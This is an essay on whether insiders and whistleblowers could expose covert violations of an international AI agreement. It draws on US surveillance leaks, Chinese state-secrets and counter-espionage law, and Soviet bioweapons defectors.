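In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to monitor some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the usual court warrants. The *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 draft by the agency's Inspector General, counts over 190 people cleared to know about the programme in its first 30 days and over 500 by June 2002. The total had reached 3,033 by January 2007, though this includes people cleared after the press exposed the programme. Nearly two thirds worked at the NSA. These figures are public because Snowden later leaked the draft (Sanchez, 2013).

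Many of those people could not easily have judged whether the programme was legal. Most of the NSA's operations staff were not allowed to see the president's order, and the vice president's lawyer twice refused to let NSA officials read the Justice Department's original legal opinion. The agency's inspector general found this secrecy "odd". An engineer on a covert AI project might likewise know exactly what she is building but not what the treaty says about it or what her government has declared.

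Some people objected inside the government. One official told Risen and Lichtblau that he had complained privately to someone in Congress but nothing came of it (*Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers Without Courts*, 2005). The NSA gave members of Congress and their staff 17 briefings before the exposure, and its director, Michael Hayden, said nobody at any of its briefings suggested stopping the programme, according to the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Senior Justice Department and FBI officials had more success in March 2004, when they came close to resigning and the White House agreed to modify the programme. All these objections were made in secret, so if the programme had broken a treaty, the other side would not have learned of even the most serious one.

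James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, reporters at the *New York Times*, had a draft of the story by the autumn of 2004. In The Intercept (2018), Risen described what happened next. Shortly before the 2004 presidential election, he warned Bill Keller, the paper's executive editor, that a key source might take the story elsewhere. The warning made Keller suspect the source of political motives, and he decided not to publish. When the reporters tried again in December, Philip Taubman, the paper's Washington bureau chief, also rejected the story. By then Hayden had invited Taubman to the NSA for a private briefing, and a senior Democrat in Congress had called him to defend the programme.

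Risen put the story in a book due out in January 2006. He also approached another national news organisation about a job and offered to bring a major story, but an editor there told him they would never run one if the White House objected on national security grounds. The *Times* published on 16 December 2005, about 14 months after Keller's refusal, when the book was going to reveal the programme anyway. The editors had some reason for caution when Keller refused, because the attacks of 11 September had happened only three years earlier and officials were warning them that lives were at risk. A government running a covert AI programme would make a similar argument, perhaps claiming that its rival was cheating too.

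The government investigated the leak for years. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, had called a reporter about the wiretapping programme from a pay phone in 2004. Prosecutors eventually dropped his case and apparently did not plan to charge any other source, according to eWeek's *DoJ Drops Case Against Wiretapping Whisteblower* (2011). A court in Washington later censured him as a lawyer, though his wish to see the law obeyed counted in his favour, according to ABA Journal's *Former Justice Department lawyer is censured for telling journalist about wiretap program*.

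In January 2007 the surveillance came under orders from a secret court. The order covering foreign targets cut the number of phone numbers and addresses under surveillance from 11,000 to 3,000. The reduction lasted until Congress replaced the order with new laws in 2007 and 2008. The leak was not the only cause of the move to court orders, because the NSA Inspector General describes 18 months of work on them, which would have begun several months before publication.

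### Snowden's documents

Keller's decision to hold back the earlier story also led Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, to take his documents to journalists outside the *Times* in 2013, as WGBH's *New York Times Editor Losing Snowden Scoop Really Painful* (2014) explains. The *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing them that June.

One document was a secret court order that made the telephone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records every day. *USA Today* had reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting such records on a huge scale, but the government would not confirm it and Verizon issued a denial. Some senators knew the truth but were only free to hint at it. In 2011 Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how their government was secretly interpreting the law. Publishing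 the order ended the argument about whether the collection existed, much as Vanunu's photographs had made his story hard to dismiss.

Snowden's leak also let the courts act. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA was watching them. The leak showed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of Verizon customers, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which was one of them, could therefore sue. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records, and a few weeks later Congress voted to end it. Other programmes that Snowden exposed, including the collection of foreigners' messages from American internet companies, continued with Congress's approval.

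American prosecutors charged Snowden with theft of government property and two offences involving secret information. He now lives in Russia, which gave him asylum.

### The American germ projects

The disclosure most relevant to treaties came from Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but allows research on defences against them. Officials told the reporters about three secret American projects. From 1997 to 2000 the CIA ran Clear Vision, which built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse and some other parts. The Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to find out how easily a terrorist could do the same. It also planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the vaccine given to American soldiers, because Russian scientists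 had reported creating such a strain but had not supplied a sample. The bomb tests and the factory used only harmless substitutes for germs.

Whether the bomb was legal depended on how one read the treaty. Its rule on germs makes an exception for protective and other peaceful purposes. A separate rule bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and a State Department official argued that this covered even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. CIA lawyers replied that the project was defensive. Officials from several departments accepted the CIA's view while the work was under way but could not agree when they debated it again afterwards.

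Few people knew about all the projects. The Pentagon had not told the White House about its factory, and nobody briefed President Bill Clinton on any of the projects, even though he took a keen interest in germ weapons. The article's sources may therefore have known things about the programme that Clinton, who was formally responsible for it, did not.

The White House acknowledged the research on the day of publication and called it purely defensive, according to RFE/RL (2001). The foreign response was mild. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reported that European governments stayed silent in public, though one European official said the news would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as defence. A former lawyer for the American arms control agency called the government's reading of the convention a gross misrepresentation.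 James Leonard, who had led the American team that negotiated the convention, thought arguable violations rarely become big issues unless some country has another reason to pursue them. The attacks of 11 September, a week after the article, also drew governments' attention away.

The convention had no inspectors who could investigate. A few weeks before the article appeared, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have opened some defensive research sites to inspection, probably including the Ohio laboratory chosen to make the anthrax. Officials told Miller and colleagues that protecting the secret projects was a significant reason for the rejection. A Pentagon spokeswoman denied any connection.

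This case suggests that a leak can show what a state did without settling whether the treaty allowed it. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it let states study dangerous systems for defence. A government might then train a forbidden model and say it was only testing its defences, and the engineers, lawyers and officials involved could sincerely disagree about whether there was anything to report.

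### What American law lets an insider do

The Espionage Act punishes people for giving defence secrets to anyone not entitled to receive them, if they have reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country. The maximum sentence is ten years for each offence. The Act allows no public-interest defence, and prosecutors don't have to show that a leaker wanted to do harm. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, was prosecuted under the Act for giving a British magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier. He argued that Congress had meant the law for spies, not for people who talk to the press, but an appeals court rejected the argument in 1988.

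A separate section covers giving such information to a foreign government or a foreign citizen, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment, or death in some cases. The cooling engineer could therefore face a heavier charge for telling a foreign treaty inspector about a classified site than for revealing it publicly through a newspaper. Congress would have to change the law before an American insider could safely use a verifier's channel, for instance by entitling inspectors to receive reports of violations.

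Intelligence staff have a legal route to Congress under the 1998 law on urgent concerns. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) explains that an employee first takes her complaint to her agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and pass it to the head of the agency. The head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general rejects or misreports her complaint, she can approach the committees herself. But she must first tell the head of the agency, who may be running the covert programme she is complaining about, and follow the head's instructions on security.

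The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an agency could try to describe a dispute over a treaty's meaning as one. It does not protect anyone who takes classified information to the press or a foreign government. Protection against reprisals came only in 2012, through a presidential directive. Congress put it into law in 2014 but did not fill gaps in the protection of contractors like Snowden until 2018.

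Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped with an official audit of the agency's programmes in 2003. He later alleged that the NSA had punished him for helping by sidelining him and suspending his access to classified information, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*. He also complained to the press about waste, although a secret official report had already made similar criticisms, according to Government Executive's *A Whistleblowing Precedent* (2011). Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, then dropped those charges in a plea bargain in which he admitted misusing a computer.

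These channels depend on officials whom a president can remove. Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, reports that Donald Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence staff are learning from dismissals and lost security clearances to keep quiet. According to its own *Semiannual Report* (2026), the office of the Intelligence Community Inspector General still lacks the system the law requires for tracking whistleblower complaints across the agencies, and relies on reports from only a few of them. But complaints can still reach Congress. In May 2025, according to KVIA, the office received one about Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and later outlined it to both intelligence committees.

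### What happens after the leak

Vanunu's sentence would not look lenient in a dictatorship, but in an open state other people can usually do more with a secret once it is out. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. After the surveillance story, Congress ordered five inspectors general to investigate, and a lawsuit by the *New York Times* later forced the release of part of their classified report, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*. A few officials who spoke anonymously in 2004 had set off years of work by people who took much smaller risks.

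Leaks to the press would help a treaty verifier a great deal, because it could read about violations in the newspaper. An American who would never speak to a Chinese official might speak to a reporter in Washington, and Beijing would learn of the violation the next morning. A whistleblower in a closed state would have to get the information out of the country herself. Reports that stay inside official channels don't help the verifier in this way. For example, members of Congress heard about the surveillance programme within weeks of its start, but the public didn't learn of it for four years.

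### Secrets that held

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, but the public did not learn about the atomic bomb until the United States dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945. Most workers did not know what they were making. American newspapers followed a voluntary censorship code. The *Cleveland Press* ran a story in March 1944 about a secret city in New Mexico under J. Robert Oppenheimer, but the story did not spread. Vice President Harry Truman learned the details only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

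Rotblat, who later wanted scientists to put mankind ahead of their country, kept the secret himself. He left the laboratory at Los Alamos late in 1944, once he knew that Germany was not close to a bomb, and agreed not to tell his colleagues why. He had strong moral objections and first-hand knowledge, but he told nobody outside the project. He had no international authority to go to, and his country was at war.

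Joseph Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Several people, including the Los Alamos physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed its secrets to Soviet intelligence. The United States had no comparable source in the Soviet programme, and it discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 when an aircraft picked up radioactive dust. A secret kept from voters can therefore still reach a rival, which is what matters for detecting a violation. But Moscow could not have shown other countries its evidence without exposing Fuchs.

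Some of the silence was due to the war, since people who thought they were helping to defeat Hitler had good reason to keep quiet. But some secrets lasted long into peacetime. Around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes, and most of the British public heard nothing about it until the 1970s. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams under a programme called SHAMROCK, which ended only when Congress was investigating the intelligence agencies. Bletchley's staff were proud of their work and had little to expose. SHAMROCK was legally doubtful, but few people were involved. A covert AI programme could have both advantages if it had a small staff who believed they were protecting their country.

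A history of famous leaks omits secrets that are still hidden, so it makes open states look worse at keeping secrets than they are. The omission also limits any reporting rate calculated from these cases, because nobody can count the staff of programmes that never leaked. The 3,033 people cleared for the surveillance programme are a useful denominator for that programme only.

Historians could reduce the bias by starting from programmes that governments declassified on their own schedule and checking how many had leaked before then. Even that sample would lean towards secrets that officials were willing to release. A government that had cheated on a treaty undetected would have a reason to keep the records classified.

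## Chinese secrecy law and the insider who talks to foreigners

Unlike an American, a Chinese AI engineer who wants to leak a secret has no domestic newspaper that is free to print it, so a foreign inspector may be the only person she could tell who would act on it. But Chinese law punishes telling a foreigner much more severely than telling the public. Someone who publishes state secrets online faces up to seven years in prison, while someone who supplies them to a foreign organisation can get a life sentence. The US Espionage Act makes a similar distinction, but for a narrower range of information.

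Suppose China has joined an agreement that requires it to declare every training run above 10^25 operations. An engineer at a private AI company in Hangzhou is working on a run four times that size and notices that it is missing from the list her government gave the verifier. When an inspector visits, she tells him the run's size, its dates and where the chips are, but hands over no code or documents. Her legal position depends first on whether the information was secret.

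### Who decides what is secret

Under China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, information should be a state secret if leaking it may harm the country's security or interests in fields such as politics, the economy, defence or foreign affairs (*Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024, LexisNexis English text). The subjects it lists include science and technology. Leaking evidence that China had broken a treaty would almost certainly harm its interests in foreign affairs, so the violation itself could be a reason for secrecy. An American executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law. The Chinese law has no equivalent rule, although it provides for disciplining managers whose wrongful classification has serious consequences.

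Under the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), the head of an organisation, or someone the head appoints, approves each classification. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels (top secret, secret and confidential), while city bodies can use only the lower two. A private company normally can't classify information itself, but if it works on a project that a ministry has classified, it must apply the ministry's level. The Hangzhou run would therefore be secret from the start if the government had ordered it.

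If the company was hiding the run from Beijing, perhaps nobody had classified it when the engineer spoke, but she might still be convicted. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation that lets courts convict someone for passing on an unmarked item if she knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security and interests (reproduced by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China in *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*). When a court needs to know whether something was a state secret, and at what level, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides, so officials can settle the central question of the trial after they have arrested her.

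Those officials are not neutral in a case about a state programme. The 2024 revision wrote the Communist Party's leadership of secrecy work into the law, and a central party body directs that work nationwide. If party leaders had approved the undeclared run, the officials judging whether it was secret would ultimately answer to the leaders who approved it.

The revision also mentions "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but would have some adverse effect if leaked. The law firm WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) criticises the law's broad definitions for giving the government discretion over whom to prosecute. The policy blog Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that foreigners have overreacted. It points out that the rule on work secrets is aimed at government bodies, that American agencies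 have a similar category, and that the revision requires classification to be "necessary and reasonable". This is a fair reading for most businesses, but the rule applies to "organs and units", which the law defines to include any organisation that handles state secrets, so an AI company with a classified contract could also be covered.

### The offences and the sentences

Prosecutors would charge the engineer mainly under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which punishes anyone who illegally provides state secrets or intelligence to an overseas organisation or individual. The Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" broadly, as anything that concerns national security and interests and either is not public or should not be. Prosecutors could therefore call the run intelligence even if the secrecy administration decided that it was not a state secret.

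| What she gave the foreigner | Usual sentence |
|---|---|
| One top secret item, or three at the secret level | 10 years to life |
| One item at the secret level, or three confidential ones | 5 to 10 years |
| One confidential item, or "intelligence" | Up to 5 years |
| A company's commercial secret | Up to 5 years; more if serious |

Serious harm to the country can move a state secrets or intelligence case into a higher sentencing band. The text in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) allows the death penalty for the gravest cases. The sentence could also depend on how a court counts items. If officials had classified the run at the secret level, and a court treated its size, dates and location as three items instead of one, the minimum sentence would double from five years to ten.

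Prosecutors could also accuse her of espionage under Article 110, which normally carries at least ten years in prison. They would have to show that she had joined an espionage organisation or accepted a task from one, and the Ministry of State Security decides which organisations count. It would be strange for the ministry to list a treaty body that China had joined. But under the MIRI draft treaty, that body would forward everything it received to the United States, so a prosecutor could argue that she was really working for American intelligence.

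The Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, makes that argument easier. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023) reports that "relying on" an espionage organisation or obtaining documents or data related to national security without permission can now count as spying. A prison sentence still requires a crime under the Criminal Law, but without one, state security officers can detain a person for up to 15 days and fine her. The broader definition also gives them grounds to investigate an engineer who has revealed nothing secret, and an investigation alone could end her career.

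If the information was purely commercial, she could face a newer charge of supplying business secrets abroad. China IP Law Update notes that the recipient can be any foreigner, whereas the comparable American offence requires a link to a foreign government. A Shanghai court sentenced a man named Zheng to two and a half years and fined him 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) in the first such case it accepted, according to the law firm Schwegman.

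None of these offences has a public-interest defence. The engineer could argue that she could not have known the run was sensitive, but the omission that led her to speak is also good evidence that she did know. She could confess and hope for a lighter sentence. If China had promised to let people report violations, her best argument would be that she had not acted "illegally" under Article 111. A court would probably reject this unless a Chinese statute also allowed the report.

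She would have to make these arguments in a closed hearing, because the 2018 Criminal Procedure Law bars the public from cases involving state secrets. The law also requires a suspect in a national security case to get the investigators' permission to see her lawyer during the investigation.

### Colleagues who have to report her

Rotblat wanted national law to make reporting treaty violations a civic duty, but Chinese law creates almost the opposite duty. Under the State Secrets Law, any citizen who finds that someone has leaked a state secret, or may be about to, must act at once to limit the damage and tell the organisation concerned. A colleague who overheard the engineer talking to the inspector would break the law by staying quiet, at least if he knew the run was secret. Internet companies must stop transmitting suspected state secrets, keep the records and notify the authorities.

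The National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a general duty for organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. Foreign governments mostly worry that it could force Chinese companies to spy abroad. Chinese officials reply that it requires only help that is otherwise lawful. There is little public evidence of how often agencies invoke it. The engineer faces a more immediate risk at home, where state security officers could ask her employer for her messages and door records. The company would have no obvious ground for refusing. The officers could also ask managers to find out what each employee had told the inspector.

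In 2017 Beijing's city state security bureau offered between 10,000 and 500,000 yuan for useful information about spies. National rules from 2022 provide more than 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, for the most valuable reports. In 2023 the Ministry of State Security opened a public account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, which it uses to warn people about foreign agents and encourage them to call its hotline. The state-run Global Times (2024) defends the revised Counter-Espionage Law, saying that it clarifies which activities are lawful and encourages all of society to take part in counter-espionage.

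These campaigns must produce many mistaken reports, and a hotline full of complaints about tourists with cameras is an inefficient way to catch a careful whistleblower. But the engineer doesn't know which of her colleagues would call it, and that may be enough to stop her from asking what they think before she acts. Many of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had first raised their concerns inside their organisation, but in a secret Chinese project even that could be dangerous.

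Companies need official approval for some kinds of classified work, including weapons research, and must vet the staff who will handle secrets. Those employees must have "good political quality", complete secrecy training and sign a pledge, and their employer must check on them regularly. A government choosing staff for a covert AI programme could therefore rely on a loyalty test that the law already requires.

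### Travel limits on AI researchers

An engineer who feared these controls might wait until she was abroad to talk, but this is becoming harder. Under the State Secrets Law, people in classified posts need approval to leave the country, and the 2024 revision explicitly extended travel limits into a cooling-off period after the job ends. Their duty to keep the secrets continues after the cooling-off period.

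The authorities have also been restricting travel by people at private AI companies, many of whom may never have held a classified post. In March 2025 staff at DeepSeek began handing in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. At about the same time, officials warned leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for foreign trips. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Ghosh 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

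By September the limits had reached some families. *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account of further Bloomberg reporting, describes AI and chip executives whose spouses and children need approval even for short trips. The rule is not a total ban, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many families it covers. But it may matter more to a potential whistleblower than a rule about her own passport. If she can travel but her children cannot, she has a strong reason to come home and say nothing while she is away.

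A new border regulation took effect the same month. It lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The law firm Han Kun (2026) emphasises that the authorities need an actual violation and must give written notice of the facts, and that they may not stop people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) reports an official assurance that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. The consulting company TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of the power by early November.

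If Han Kun is right, the regulation can't be the basis for the restrictions that Bloomberg described, which apply to people because of their work. But the Counter-Espionage Law lets the Ministry of State Security keep a citizen in the country if it thinks her departure could endanger national security, even if she has broken no rule. An employer can also ask employees for their passports, and few would refuse.

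These limits are probably meant mainly to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese technology and staff. In April 2026 China blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. But restricting travel also reduces the number of people who could safely talk to a treaty verifier. This strengthens the case for the compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose, because those would take place inside China and so would not require anyone to have a passport.

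### Reporting to Chinese regulators

China does encourage some whistleblowing. Its constitution gives citizens the right to report officials who break the law, and the Criminal Law punishes officials who retaliate against those who do. Since 2021 market regulators have offered rewards for reports of serious violations in areas such as food, medicines and dangerous equipment, and the rules specifically encourage employees to report their own companies. The maximum reward is 1 million yuan (about $140,000), twice the most that Beijing's state security bureau offered for reporting a spy.

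Such reports can have large effects. In 2018, inspectors acting on a tip that Chinese media attributed to an employee found that the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine. Regulators fined the company about 9.1 billion yuan, and police arrested its chairwoman. The government had good reason to want this information, because the company had deceived regulators and frightened millions of parents.

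An AI company that hid a training run from Beijing would be in a similar position, and the engineer could report it to a Chinese regulator without speaking to a foreigner. But China would have to change its rules to make such reporting dependable. The 2023 regulation on generative AI lets users complain to the authorities, but it covers only services offered to the public in China, not models still in development. The reward scheme for market violations was not written for AI training either. China could fix both problems without giving up any control over secrets, so asking for these changes would be a reasonable first step in an agreement.

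If the government had ordered the run, however, a report to a regulator would mainly tell the authorities which engineer had a conscience.

### Could a treaty exempt her?

Chinese law leaves room for an exemption. The State Secrets Law preserves statutory duties to publish information, and it allows organisations to give state secrets to foreign bodies under procedures that the state sets. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes only illegal disclosure. The national legislature could therefore legalise reporting a treaty violation to the verifier, even if the details were secret. It would be wise to amend the Criminal Law, the State Secrets Law and the Counter-Espionage Law at the same time, so that prosecutors could not choose a different charge.

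China has already adapted its law to one intrusive treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. It ratified the convention in 1997, declared its former weapons production facilities, and has since received hundreds of international inspections. Chinese regulations require chemical companies to supply data for the country's declarations and cooperate with inspectors. So the secrecy system can allow foreigners to ask detailed questions about sensitive factories, provided the government has agreed beforehand.

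The convention's interviews are a much weaker precedent for whistleblowing. Representatives of the inspected state attend and can object to questions they consider irrelevant. An employee who answers is helping her government carry out an inspection it has accepted. The convention does not require any country to let employees contact inspectors on their own, so neither China nor any other country has had to create the exemption that an AI agreement would need.

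Even a well-written exemption would help only if engineers trusted it, and they would have reasons not to. Chinese courts operate under party leadership, and in 2017 Zhou Qiang, then chief justice, publicly told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence. A judge who wanted to protect a whistleblower would have to defy the party in a closed trial, and the secrecy administration could say the exemption did not apply.

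In 2021 Chinese courts also put secrecy ahead of an international commitment when they tried two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, on spying charges. Canada said that a consular agreement entitled its diplomats to attend, but the courts kept them out because the cases involved state secrets. If China would not admit diplomats to the trial of a foreigner whose case was famous around the world, an unknown engineer has little reason to expect observers at her trial.

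The government could make the promise more believable. The Ministry of State Security could announce the exemption on the same WeChat account where it warns people about spies. Inspectors could hold interviews without officials in the room, and the treaty could give the verifier the right to observe the trial of anyone who had spoken to it. The most convincing evidence would be a case in which an engineer reported a company, the report embarrassed Beijing, and she was still in her job a year later. A few such cases might persuade employees of commercial companies that reporting was safe. They would reassure someone on a secret military project much less, because they would show only that the government tolerates reports of violations other than its own.

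## Defectors, informants and leaks from authoritarian states

Severe penalties like China's have not always kept insiders quiet. Insiders have exposed Soviet germ weapons, a new Russian nerve agent and an epidemic that Chinese officials were hiding. But most of the weapons secrets took more than a decade to come out, and one Iraqi informant made up a weapons programme, a claim that helped to justify a war.

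### A treaty violation with 65,000 staff

The Soviet Union was already violating the Biological Weapons Convention when it came into force in March 1975. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the decision to expand the Soviet germ-weapons programme to the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the convention. In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, which supposedly made medicines and vaccines, to do much of the work. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson) puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, roughly 30,000 of them at Biopreparat.

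Most of these people did not know what their work was for. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes cover stories, known as "legends", that gave each secret project a peaceful or defensive purpose. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, describes four levels of clearance. At the first, a recruit might study how a bacterium causes disease and notice only that she was not supposed to talk to people in the laboratory next door. At the second, managers told her that the work was a defence against American germ weapons. They revealed its offensive purpose only at the third level, and described particular weapons only at the fourth. The size of the staff is therefore a poor guide to how many people could have reported the violation.

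### The dispute over Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores blew across part of the city, killing at least 68 people. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, traces the first public report to a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany that October. By March 1980 American military intelligence had accounts from four Soviet informants. The most important informant was a doctor who knew that colleagues were treating patients whose symptoms were not consistent with eating infected food. Satellite images and intercepted signals also pointed to roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant.

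People in a closed state talked within a year, and they were broadly right, but their accounts could not settle the matter. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and refused to let foreigners investigate. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence, and he doubted it, partly because most of it was second-hand. An American professor who lived in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson told the US Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

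His caution was reasonable, since the American government had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and never substantiated the charge. But he was wrong about Sverdlovsk. In 1992, 13 years after the accident, Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, acknowledged it and let Meselson's team visit. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Proof of the leak alone would not have established a violation, because the convention allows research on defences.

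American agencies suspected a violation long before they could prove one. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet from 1986, said that the Soviet programme broke the convention. But according to a secret CIA assessment from the 1980s, existing data did not firmly tie the new germ agents to known weapons tests. The CIA's own arms control chief, whom Smithson quotes, thought such estimates too often went beyond the evidence. Yet the programme turned out to be ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

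### Fifteen years without a defector

According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), nobody from Biopreparat defected in its first fifteen years. Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, was the organisation's first deputy chief. Scientists had no free newspaper or opposition politician to approach, and many lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps. The KGB, the Soviet security service, spied on them constantly and let only a handful of the most trusted travel abroad, so the few who had a chance to defect were those it considered least likely to do so.

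Many also had a patriotic reason to stay silent. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) includes former scientists' recollections of compulsory KGB briefings claiming that the United States was secretly developing germ weapons too. Some found the briefings crude, but others may have believed the claim, and they had no easy way to check it.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in October 1989 and revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons. While in France on business, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. His wife was waiting for him at the airport in Moscow. At a meeting a few weeks later, one of his former colleagues proposed killing him, but a KGB officer ended the discussion. Pasechnik died in 2001, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological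 weapons*.

Alibek left three years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and he had resigned from Biopreparat. A friend in the KGB hinted that Alibek would never get permission to go abroad with his family. When he visited New York in September 1992, American officials urged him to stay and promised to get his wife and children out later. He refused, went back to Moscow, and secretly flew out with them soon afterwards.

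### What the defectors changed

Pasechnik, a senior manager, gave the British a detailed account that was far better than anything they had before, but it did not end the programme. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1989 but did not raise the subject, because he had other urgent business, including the future of Germany. The two Western governments did not formally protest until a meeting on 14 May 1990, according to Soviet notes obtained by Hoffman (2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). That was nearly seven months after the defection, a delay that would be serious under an AI agreement.

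The Soviet side had used the time to prepare. Biopreparat decided to destroy all evidence of weapons work at Pasechnik's institute and turn it into a real civilian laboratory. When the foreign ministry suggested being slightly more open about Sverdlovsk, the defence minister objected and the diplomats backed down. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that his country had no biological weapons. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to stop, without success.

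British and American experts visited some of the sites from January 1991. The staff had memorised cover stories, but the visitors saw chambers for testing germ clouds and left more suspicious. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. After further defections, Russia agreed that September to open military sites as well, but its negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The defectors told rival governments the truth, but those governments could not make the Soviet Union or Russia comply.

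The public learned of this late. The Spectator (1993) noted that no British newspaper or magazine had yet named Pasechnik, more than three years after he arrived. British officials chose whom to tell, so an international verifier would have depended on their willingness to share the information.

### Mirzayanov and the secret law

Vil Mirzayanov had worked for decades at Moscow's main chemical weapons institute. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that the institute had secretly developed a powerful new nerve agent, which became known as Novichok. Diplomats had just finished drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Mirzayanov feared that the institute would hide the agent to avoid destroying it.

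Police arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October. He faced up to eight years in prison, although chemical weapons were not on the list of state secrets when he wrote the article. The prime minister added them retroactively in a secret order the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial 'a Crime'* (1994). When the closed trial began in January 1994, Mirzayanov refused to take part and went back to jail for about a month.

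The prosecution of Mirzayanov collapsed on 11 March 1994, officially because he had committed no crime (Iofe Center, *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*). In an article that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan put into the Congressional Record (Moynihan 1994, *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*), the journalist David Wise gives much of the credit to Western pressure. The American ambassador had publicly called it strange to prosecute someone for telling the truth about an activity that was contrary to a treaty. Mirzayanov then sued for damages and won (The Moscow Times, *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*), but lost the money on appeal (The Moscow Times, *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*).

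Foreign attention may not protect less famous people. In *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016), Vladimir Uglev, another scientist who spoke out, says he expects prosecution because the secret programme caused so little outcry abroad.

The case is weaker evidence about closed states than it first appears, because Russia in 1992 had a newspaper willing to print the article and a government that wanted American help with disarmament. Mirzayanov also had not clearly exposed a treaty violation, since the convention was not yet in force. Publicity did little to control the weapon. In Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*, Mirzayanov argues that the convention's lists left out Novichok agents because Russia kept the agents secret. Governments added them to the lists only in 2019, after someone had used one to poison a former Russian spy in England.

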